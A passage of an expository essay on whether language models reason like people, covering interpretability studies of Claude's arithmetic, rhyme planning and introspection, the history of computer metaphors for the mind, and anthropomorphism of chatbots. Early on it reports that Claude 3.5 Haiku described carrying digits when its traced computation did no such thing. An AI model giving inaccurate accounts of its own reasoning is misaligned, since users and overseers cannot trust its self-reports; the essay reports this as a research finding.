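Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. An estimate of 92 is close enough, and the model answers 95.

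The model uses its estimate of the answer's size in place of the carrying step in the school method. If the estimate had been below 90, the answer would have been 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. As with Pascal's calculator, the same wrong answer could have two different causes.

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the computation for this longer prompt, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. Someone who compared the model's reply with a schoolchild's, as Newell and Simon compared transcripts, would have found that the two matched and wrongly concluded that the model adds the way the child does.

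The last-digit path works like a small table of one-digit sums. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people have memorised such a table too. Even this resemblance is uncertain, because psychologists still dispute whether adults recall small sums or count very fast.

The same last-digit feature is active in texts that don't look like sums. In one, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums and their answers.

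Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier studied single neurons in four other models. To find the important ones, they ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's activity with its activity from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this changed the answer's probability a lot, they counted the component as important. In the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to do the arithmetic.

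Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely to be the model's answer. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results from 130 to 165, and a third for results that end in 8. None of the three rules alone gives the answer to 226 − 68, but 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics".

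Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they disabled every neuron matched to one kind of rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got many of the affected sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer. The researchers admit that they chose the kinds of rule themselves, by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

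In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied several models, including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. According to the paper, a model represents a number partly by its position on several circles and adds two numbers by combining their angles, something like turning a dial. One circle repeats every ten numbers, so each number is 36 degrees further on than the last. The number 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180 degrees. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

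On a circle that goes round once every hundred numbers, each step is only 3.6 degrees. A turn of 36 steps followed by one of 59 ends at 342 degrees, the position of 95. A small error on this circle would give a neighbouring number, such as 94 or 96, but the ten-number circle could still give the correct last digit.

These accounts may partly describe the same computation in different terms. A neuron that favours results ending in 8, for example, could be responding to a position on the ten-number circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept other researchers' earlier reports that models use such circular patterns, but think these patterns are only part of the mechanism.

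None of the three accounts involves carrying from one column to the next, possibly because of how these models' input is split into tokens. In Llama 3, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the input lacks the separate digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model with a separate token for each digit might add differently.

### Choosing a rhyme and chaining facts

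Some other findings look more like human thinking. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, even though it produces one token at a time. When the researchers weakened the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70 per cent of the time.

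The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features they identified may not have included one for the planned word. The experiment shows that a system trained to predict the next token can prepare for a later one. It is much weaker evidence that the model writes verse as people do, because the researchers did not study human poets.

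Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method to look for hidden steps in newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activity affects the model's tendency to produce that word immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then list the words the model was most disposed to produce at any given point, even if it never produced them.

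In one test, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The list included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

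Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly, so the model apparently found the animal first and then used it to find the number. They had considered a simpler explanation, that the activity for "ant" already contained some of the activity for "6", but in that case both swaps should work in the same layers.

The method also showed the steps of a longer calculation. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in a later layer, and 49 near the end. A person would probably write down the same numbers in the same order, but so would any system that does the three operations one at a time. The list also doesn't show whether the model got from 4 and 17 to 21 by carrying, by turning a dial or by some other method.

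### Reports on internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can report what happens inside them. The researchers insert the activity for a chosen concept into a model and ask what it notices. Because they know what they inserted, they can check the report against it. They found that models have "at least a limited, functional form" of introspective awareness, so the model's false account of 36 + 59 does not mean that such reports can never be accurate.

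Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test. They added the activity for "lightning" while the model was processing the question, and its reply described a thought about lightning. In most trials the reply named the added concept, but not before it described the thought, so the added activity did not just make the model name the concept at the first opportunity. However, they had identified this activity by its effect on the model's words, so they expected some success.

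The researchers next split the pattern of activity for a concept into the part their word lists captured and the rest. The captured part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the pattern. In one experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers swapped the captured part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. The model's reports apparently depend on a small part of its activity.

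The model can do other tasks without that part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the activity for the word "Spanish" with the activity for "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Writes Spanish | Writes Spanish |
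| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed what the model said about the language, but not its ability to write in it. People also do many things without being able to say how, such as forming a grammatical sentence.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see a similarity to their own theory of the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it and we can report it. Gurnee and colleagues designed their study with this theory in mind, but they selected the activity only for its connection with words, so its role in hidden reasoning was a discovery.

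Dehaene and Naccache also suggest that models, like people, can report only some of their own processing accurately, though they say the evidence is still limited. The false account of addition fits this idea, but it is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the model could have learned from text to describe the school method whether or not it had access to its own activity.

Gurnee and colleagues also list several differences from the brain. Loops of nerve cells keep information active in the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes activity forward through its layers once for each token. The model can consult distant text as easily as recent text. People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, while the researchers found about 25 active words at a time in the model. Many of these words overlap in meaning, though, and a later analysis suggested that they represent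 about six separate ideas.

### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanism. The imitation network leaves gaps that they cannot interpret. The original method also took the attention steps as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to explain them. Researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the tracing work, according to Neuronpedia.

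Some interventions also worked only at unnatural strengths. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the "synonym" features at six times their usual strength. This shows that the features can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at normal strength.

Researchers also disagree about whether features are the right units. This matters for strong equivalence, which requires the same basic operations. If the features come partly from how researchers trained the imitation network, steps described in terms of features may not be the model's own steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a computation as compactly with ordinary neurons as with learned features.

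In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, arguing that most neurons can be understood without any such imitation. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By this count, preliminary checks of one open model suggested that roughly 90 per cent have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. Many apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be connected. For instance, a neuron that responded to the *Titanic* often also responded when the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

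The next month, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues at the company Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So each neuron might be easy to describe while the whole computation is still too large for anyone to follow.

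In November 2026, Anthropic published similar evidence in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it added "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

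A neuron can have one clear job without being a step in a procedure. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found are each easy to understand, but it takes many of them together to produce an answer. Still, some of the neurons they studied and some of Lindsey and colleagues' features respond to ranges of numbers, so that finding does not depend on whether researchers study neurons or features.

### What strong equivalence would require

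Even with a complete account of the model, we would still need an account of the human mind to compare it with. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping concepts "remains a dream for neuroscientists", because nobody can replace "Texas" with "California" in a person's brain. We now know more about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 than about how any particular person does. One person might carry the 1, while another might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1.

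Internal evidence can already count against strong equivalence. People take longer over sums that need a carry, as we would expect if they carry. A model that combines a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit has no carrying step to slow it down or go wrong, but it should make mistakes when its estimate is off by more than five. If the model's errors followed that pattern and a person's depended on the number of carries, the two would be using different procedures, even if their answers usually agreed.

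Researchers could start looking for evidence of strong equivalence with the question about Dallas. If people who were interrupted just before answering recognised the word "Texas" faster than "Nevada", this would suggest that they too retrieve the state before its capital. People and the model would then share a two-step procedure, at least in outline. Strong equivalence would also require them to carry out each step by the same basic operations.

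A further test is to disturb the same step in a brain and a model and compare the effects. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that Anthropic adapt tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the activity for "France" from some of the earlier layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often as before when it was supposed to name a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the role of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold back an obvious response. This comparison is more informative than a general likeness in conversation because it concerns one specific function, but a brain and a transformer could still hold back a word by quite different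 operations.

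## How scientists' tools become theories of the mind

In 2014, before he compared the brain with a language model, Dehaene described consciousness as information circulating within "a dense switchboard of cortical neurons". Critics of the computer model often list older comparisons like this one to suggest that scientists describe the mind in terms of the newest technology, and that the computer is only the latest example.

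### The familiar list

The best-known list of technologies to which people have compared the mind is in Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Searle writes that in his childhood people assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard ("What else could it be?"). He adds that the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington thought the brain worked like a telegraph system, that Freud compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, and that Leibniz compared it to a mill. A similar list, published by the computer scientist John Daugman in 1990, begins with the water technology of the ancient world. Other lists start with Plato's wax tablet.

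Some of these entries have much better support than others. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, the biologist Matthew Cobb (2021) found the original wording for several of them.

| Comparison | Usually credited to | What the sources show |
|---|---|---|
| Wax tablet | Plato | In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares memory to a block of wax, then finds that this cannot explain how someone could think 7 and 5 make 11. |
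| Catapult | "Some of the ancient Greeks" | Searle names nobody and writes only "I am told". |
| Water pipes | Descartes | He suggested that nerves work hydraulically, like the moving statues in Parisian parks. |
| Mill | Leibniz | He used the mill to argue that machinery cannot explain perception. |
| Telegraph | Helmholtz | In 1863 he compared nerves to telegraph wires. |
| Telephone exchange | Bergson | He called the brain "no more than a kind of central telephonic exchange". |

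The list also changes as people repeat it. Helmholtz wrote about nerves, but an essay published by History News Network describes him as comparing the whole brain to a telegraph. According to Searle, Freud used hydraulic and electromagnetic systems as his models, whereas *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (Marcus, 2015) names a steam engine. UC San Diego's lecture slides connect the four humours of Greek medicine with the water clock, but a likeness between the two does not show that the clock inspired the theory.

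Scientists who made these comparisons often knew that the comparisons had limits. In an 1894 lecture, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal described a single nerve cell as an apparatus for receiving, transmitting and distributing currents. But he rejected the telegraph network as a model of the whole brain, because he thought people could improve their brains through mental exercise, which could not add new lines to such a network.

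*Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, by Gentner and Grudin, measures how common such comparisons were more systematically than a list of famous examples can. They read the first issue of one volume of the journal *Psychological Review* from each decade between 1894 and 1975, and found 265 metaphors for the mind in 68 articles. Early authors often described ideas as living things or as objects in space. One wrote that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than from a person to a name, as a fish swims more easily downriver. Only five metaphors in the first third of the period compared the mind to mathematical, physical or artificial systems, but these comparisons were the largest group in the last third.

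That trend fits the critics' suspicion, but Gentner and Grudin offered another explanation. Comparing the mind to a system of connected parts, unlike comparing it to a fish, yields testable predictions. Psychologists may therefore have chosen metaphors that were better as well as more fashionable. Gentner and Grudin were cautious about this because they were judging the metaphors of their own time.

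### Discovery and acceptance

Everyone in the nineteenth century knew about telegraphs, but psychologists did not analyse their results with them. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), in *From Tools to Theories*, made a narrower claim about the instruments and methods that scientists use in their own work. He called it the tools-to-theories heuristic, and it has two steps:

- **Discovery:** once a tool has become part of a scientist's daily practice, it suggests a new theory.
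- **Acceptance:** other scientists are more likely to accept the theory if they use the tool too.

Gigerenzer applied this account to a group of theories that appeared after about 1955, not to all of science or even all of psychology. His main example was statistics.

### The mind as a statistician

For more than a century, psychologists had used the idea of a threshold to explain how people hear faint sounds. They held that a listener hears a tone if its effect on the nervous system is strong enough, and otherwise does not. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that the listener instead decides whether a tone was present, as a statistician does when testing a hypothesis.

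Tanner and Swets took the mathematics of signal detection theory from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In a Neyman–Pearson test, a statistician compares two hypotheses by calculating how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. If this ratio passes a set limit, the statistician accepts the first hypothesis. The limit depends on how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be. In Tanner and Swets's theory, the hypotheses are "noise only" and "noise plus a tone". The mistakes are a false alarm, when the listener reports a tone that was not there, and a miss.

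Suppose the effect of noise on a listener follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a tone adds 1 to the effect. A cautious listener who reports a tone only when the effect is above 1 will detect 50 per cent of the tones and give false alarms on 16 per cent of the trials without a tone. An eager listener with equally good hearing, who reports a tone whenever the effect is above 0, will detect 84 per cent of the tones but give false alarms on 50 per cent of the trials without one.

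If two people hear equally well but one is more willing to report a tone, an experimenter who counts only the tones each person detects will conclude that the eager listener has better hearing. To see that the two differ only in caution, the experimenter must include trials without a tone and count the false alarms. As far as Gigerenzer could tell, psychologists did not commonly record both misses and false alarms before they learned this kind of statistics. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory seemed "inconsistent with the large quantity of existing data" and criticised the form of those data, so the old results can't have suggested the theory. Tanner called the mind a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and in unpublished flowcharts he drew a little statistician at work inside the brain.

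Harold Kelley's 1967 theory of how people explain events came from a different statistical tool, the analysis of variance, which tests whether a result varies with one factor or another. About 70 per cent of experimental articles in psychology used it by then. Kelley proposed that ordinary people run a similar test without realising it. If Anna laughs at a comedian, and so does everyone else, we conclude that the comedian is the cause. If only Anna laughs, and she laughs at every comedian, we conclude that the cause is something about Anna. Before Kelley, psychologists had shown people moving dots and asked whether one seemed to push another. After Kelley, psychologists told people how often things happened, because the analysis of variance needs repeated observations.

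### What happened before the tool was standard

By 1955, more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading journals used statistical inference. Gigerenzer saw the years before then as a test of his idea. If the heuristic is right, theories of the mind as a statistician should have been rare and unpopular in those years.

He found one example of each kind. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model of perception with the same mathematics as signal detection theory, including the two overlapping bell curves. But Thurstone never took the small further step of having the mind weigh the consequences of its mistakes. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik described the mind as "an intuitive statistician", after he began using correlations in his own research. Experimental psychologists rejected the idea. Correlation was the favourite method of a rival group who studied differences between people, and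 in 1955 Ernest Hilgard called it "an instrument of the devil".

Both cases fit the heuristic, but there are only two of them. Brunswik also took several years to state his idea clearly, so his colleagues may have rejected it partly because they did not understand it.

Gigerenzer's account is more useful for finding assumptions that came with the tool. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Tversky and Kahneman asked people for the probability that it was. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 blue (80 per cent of 15) and wrongly call 17 blue (20 per cent of 85), so the probability is 12 ÷ 29, or 41 per cent. The typical answer was 80 per cent, which Tversky and Kahneman counted as an error.

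Gigerenzer objected that other statistical approaches give other answers. Assuming at the start that the two colours are equally likely, for example, gives 80 per cent. Psychology textbooks had taught statistics as a single method with a single right answer, and he thought researchers had carried this belief into their theories of reasoning. He is right that the answer depends on the starting assumption. But people need a reason to ignore the numbers of cabs, and the typical answer alone does not show that they have one.

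Many tools never became theories. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, mention the weights that early psychologists asked people to lift, the chronoscope that timed their reactions, and modern brain scanners. But they also report another historian's suggestion that Edward Tolman came to think of rats as having "cognitive maps" because he studied them in mazes. The heuristic can explain such cases afterwards, but it does not predict which tool will become a theory next.

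### How psychologists took up the computer

In the summer of 1954, Herbert Simon learned to program the IBM 701. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. They take this as a case of a tool leading to a discovery. Three years later, Simon announced that machines could think.

Simon's own words support them. He helped write a program called EPAM that modelled how people memorise things. In 1979 he explained that because computers do one thing at a time, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". A feature of the machine thus became a claim about people. The dispute over serial and parallel search shows that this claim is hard to test.

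Other psychologists were slow to follow. As late as 1969, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had carried out no simulations of thinking, even though one of its founders, George Miller, was a leading supporter of the new approach. The centre had a computer, but used it to run experiments. In 1965–66 the centre used its computer for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Getting a program to work could take months.

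From about 1961, Simon and his colleagues had government money for computer simulation, and they tried to persuade younger psychologists in his department to join in. He recalled that most of them "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared". Gigerenzer and Goldstein think the change came with personal computers in the late 1970s, and Simon found their explanation of the delay convincing.

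The dates only partly fit this explanation. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at Carnegie Mellon doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but the first Apple computer did not go on sale until 1976. Gentner and Grudin described computers as already the dominant source of system metaphors in a sample of articles that ended in 1975. Sternberg had proposed in the 1960s that people search memory step by step. Psychologists therefore seem to have begun describing the mind in computer terms before most of them had a computer on their desks. Personal computers may better explain why more psychologists began to write simulations.

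### Simon's replies

Simon welcomed the general idea ("right on!"), but insisted that his programs were theories with the same standing as the differential equations of physics, not metaphors. His position is compatible with the heuristic, which concerns where a theory comes from. A theory that began as a comparison with a machine can still make predictions, and Newell and Simon tested theirs against a student's transcript.

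In his other, more damaging reply, he agreed that the computer was "the crucial new thing" but argued that only people already "wondering how to characterize humans as information processors" could have seen how to use it. He and his colleagues had already been studying how people in organisations make decisions, including in the RAND Corporation's large experimental study of an Air Force early-warning station. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky also thought of using computers to model thought, but according to Simon they began from formal logic and "had no glimpse of heuristic search". They all knew the same kind of machine, so the machine alone cannot explain why Simon's theory took the form it did. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accepted the point, and described tools, data and theories as influencing one another in a spiral.

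Philosophers have also questioned how psychologists could be finding out the truth if they accept a theory because their departments have bought computers. This would be a serious problem if buying computers were enough to make people believe the theory. But if having computers only makes the theory easier to understand and test, psychologists can still use evidence to decide whether to keep it.

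### From brains to computers

The design of the computer also drew on a theory of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described simplified nerve cells that were either on or off, and showed that networks of them could carry out logic. For example, a cell that fires only when both its inputs are active computes "and". Cobb reports that this work inspired John von Neumann's ideas about computer design. By 1949 McCulloch was describing the nervous system as if each cell were a component "of a computing machine". Cobb thinks the original theory was wrong about real nerve cells, although the computers worked well.

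Victorians also used the telegraph comparison in both directions, describing the nerves as a telegraph and the telegraph as the nervous system of the country. Similarly, before the Logic Theorist ran on a machine, Newell and Simon tried it out with people. Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each played one part of the program. Simon had never noticed how much this resembled de Prony's workshop of human calculators, and was delighted when Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed it out.

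People normally use a metaphor to explain something unfamiliar in terms of something they know. West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, note that scientific metaphors rarely reverse direction, and that AI seems to be an exception. Turing had asked how far computers could be like minds, and Simon reversed the question by asking how far minds were like computers. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021) argues that the two-way comparison makes the mind seem simpler than it is and the computer seem wiser than it is.

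All this complicates Gigerenzer's account but does not refute it, because his heuristic describes only how a tool becomes a theory.

### Is the brain literally a computer?

Some scientists think that calling the brain a computer is a literal description rather than a metaphor. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022) that the two sides of the debate mean different things by "computer". Computer scientists, they wrote, use the word for any physical machinery that could in principle compute whatever is computable, and the brain fits that definition. In everyday use, the word means a manufactured device that works through its inputs in sequence, and the brain is not much like that. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) also defends a literal reading.

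If Richards and Lillicrap are right, psychologists could have arrived at a true belief because of the tools they used. But the broad definition implies much less than Simon claimed. It does not imply that people work through problems one step at a time or that their minds have separate subroutines, which are the features psychologists had borrowed from actual machines. Simon himself saw little use in very broad definitions, writing that any system that changes over time is computing something, but that it is "probably not profitable to characterize it that way".

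Pylyshyn had a better reason for taking the comparison literally. A psychologist who says that the mind *is* a computer, not merely *like* one, has to accept the consequences and can't drop the parts of the comparison that fail. West and Travis saw some merit in this, but warned that a metaphor can come to seem literal simply because everyone uses it. They called such a metaphor a "paraphor". Whether the computer model is a paraphor depends on how well its particular claims have done in experiments.

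### Inside the laboratories

Gigerenzer worked mainly from publications and letters, whereas the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years among researchers building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) she described how they interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. They treated knowledge as something fixed inside a person's head that they had to extract and put into the machine. She thought this left out what people know how to do but can't put into words, and what they know only through working with others. When she asked the researchers about their own jobs, they gave a similarly incomplete account, talking about writing programs and leaving out the meetings and student supervision that filled much of their day.

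Philip Agre was an AI researcher at MIT who also studied the field itself. He recalled that his training had left him hardly able to read anything from other fields without trying to turn it into a design for a program. He kept detailed notes on his daily routines and found that they bore little resemblance to carrying out plans. With David Chapman, he then built Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to the situation on the screen, without planning in advance. Agre had questioned an assumption that came from his field's tools, and he used the same tools to build an alternative.

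The historian Jamie Cohen-Cole proposed a different source for the new psychology in *The Reflexivity of Cognitive Science* (2005). He argued that its founders modelled their view of human beings in general on their idea of a good scientist, someone who forms hypotheses and thinks creatively. His account fits Harvard's centre better than Gigerenzer's does, because the centre's members rejected behaviourism years before they had a computer that worked reliably.

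### Language models as the next tool

Many psychologists now use language models in their research, so the heuristic would lead us to expect theories in which the mind is something like a language model. In an early sign of this, the Centaur team turned one language model into a model of people and used another to generate a hypothesis about what strategy people were following.

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) is an early example of the discovery step. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 problems on which people make well-known errors. The model showed several of the same effects, including the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. Since GPT-3.5 works only with patterns in language, the researchers suggested that such patterns might help cause the effects in people too. They based this idea on the model's behavior, without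 collecting new data on people.

Language models have also changed the kind of data researchers use, as Neyman–Pearson statistics did. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, notes that a tool determines what kind of input researchers can give it. Centaur, for example, could learn only from the parts of an experiment that can be written as text.

In other ways, language models do not fit the pattern of tools becoming theories well. Statistics came to psychology from outside, but psychologists did much of the early work on neural networks. Rosenblatt, Rumelhart and McClelland all presented their networks as ideas about the brain or mind before engineers turned networks into products. Some of what psychologists now find in language models is therefore an older theory of their own. Other human-like results may be copied from what people write. *Machine Psychology* (2023) also borrows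 in the opposite direction, applying the methods of psychology to language models.

Using a tool doesn't commit anyone to the theory, either. Two of Centaur's creators went on to build CORE, which contains no language model. To test the acceptance step properly, researchers could ask psychologists when they began using language models, and ask them at intervals whether they think people's minds work in a similar way. If the heuristic is right, psychologists should tend to adopt the belief after they start using the models. If they usually held the belief first, they may be choosing tools that suit what they already think.

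The GPT-3.5 study acknowledged that language might cause these effects in the model but not in people. Researchers have reported one of these effects, the endowment effect, in capuchin monkeys, which were reluctant to trade a food they had just received for another they liked equally well. Monkeys have no language, so if that result is right, patterns in language cannot be the only cause.

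## How researchers, journalists and the public describe AI

Gigerenzer's heuristic concerns scientists and their tools, but people also see minds in things they have never used. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely as geometry. Most of the others wrote about people, and often described the large triangle as a bully who fought the small one and chased the disc around a house. The students knew they were watching shapes, but they found the movement easiest to describe as a story about people.

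### Knowledge, prediction and loneliness

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three things make people more likely to anthropomorphize:

- **Available knowledge:** people know more about being human than about being anything else, so human motives come to mind first. Someone who knows how a device works has another explanation to use.
- **The wish to predict:** treating a puzzling thing as a person at least gives some idea of what it will do next.
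- **Loneliness:** people who lack company may look for it in pets, gods or gadgets.

Waytz and colleagues tested the second factor in 2010 by describing gadgets as either predictable or unpredictable. People attributed more of a mind to the unpredictable ones. To study loneliness, Epley's team asked 20 people about devices such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away to make its owner get up. Lonelier people were more inclined to credit the devices with intentions and feelings. The sample was very small, but Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found the link again in 2016 with more people. In their study, anxiety about close relationships predicted the answers better than loneliness did.

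All three factors apply to chatbots, which write like people, are hard to predict and are available at any hour. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also review an evolutionary explanation for anthropomorphism. Failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one does little harm, so our ancestors may have benefited from seeing agents where there were none. They also point out that grammar encourages the habit. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker.

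People can treat a computer politely even when they know it has no feelings. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rated a computer more highly when they answered the questionnaire on that computer than when they used another one. The participants denied doing this. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and did not find the effect, so people may stop treating a machine this way once it is familiar.

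Macrine (2026) expects chatbots to be different. Until recently, only people answered promptly and fluently, so our brains may treat such answers as a sign of a person, whatever we believe about the machine. If so, changing how chatbots write should weaken this effect more than educating users would. The evidence is still thin, but there are striking examples. In May 2026, after Claude had responded to a novel he was writing, the biologist Richard Dawkins, who keeps up with the philosophy of consciousness, told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Gleick (2026) recounts the exchange in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*.

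Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, catalogued human-like cues in ChatGPT's replies. They read 2,000 replies from a public collection and answers to 100 prompts designed to bring out human-like language. They found 17 kinds of cue, from apologies ("I apologize for the confusion") to cheerfulness ("Glad you enjoyed it!"). The catalogue shows the variety of cues but cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because the researchers chose half of the 2,000 replies for containing words such as "I" and "you" and interpreted the replies generously.

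### From "electronic brains" to research papers

Journalists called the first computers "giant brains" and "electronic brains". In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued that such coverage had exaggerated what the machines could do, raised false hopes and made people wary of using computers at work. Films used the same language. According to *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, a scientist in the 1961 comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* describes a naval computer's "cortex" and "grey matter", but gives a qualified no when asked whether it can think.

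Martin took her title from a 1963 survey, directed by Robert Lee, that asked about 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers. Lee found two sets of beliefs, one describing computers as useful tools and the other as awesome thinking machines. The two were largely independent, so a person could hold both, either or neither. People who argue today about whether the public sees AI as a tool or a mind may be overlooking that many people don't choose between the two.

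Researchers can now measure human-like wording across thousands of texts. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues introduced a method called AnthroScore in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Take a sentence about a system, such as "The model decided to skip the question", and hide the words "the model".
2. Ask a language model how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap.
3. Divide the total probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", by the probability of "it", and take the logarithm.

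Suppose the human pronouns have a total probability of 0.3 and "it" has 0.1. The ratio is 3, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. For "We ran the model on a laptop", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.4, which gives a score of about −3.7. A positive score means the sentence reads more like one about a person.

Cheng and colleagues scored sentences from some 15 years of research papers by how closely they resembled sentences about people, and found that the scores had risen over time. Papers about language models scored especially high, and news headlines scored higher than the research they reported. A writer's beliefs cannot be inferred from the score, since a researcher may write "the model decided" simply because it is short.

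For *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026), Ibrahim and Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that anthropomorphic terms had become more common in research on language models. They accept that these terms are often useful, but worry that researchers who use them may overlook good ideas, for instance by assuming that a model has to reason in ordinary language or that tests made for people are the right tests for models.

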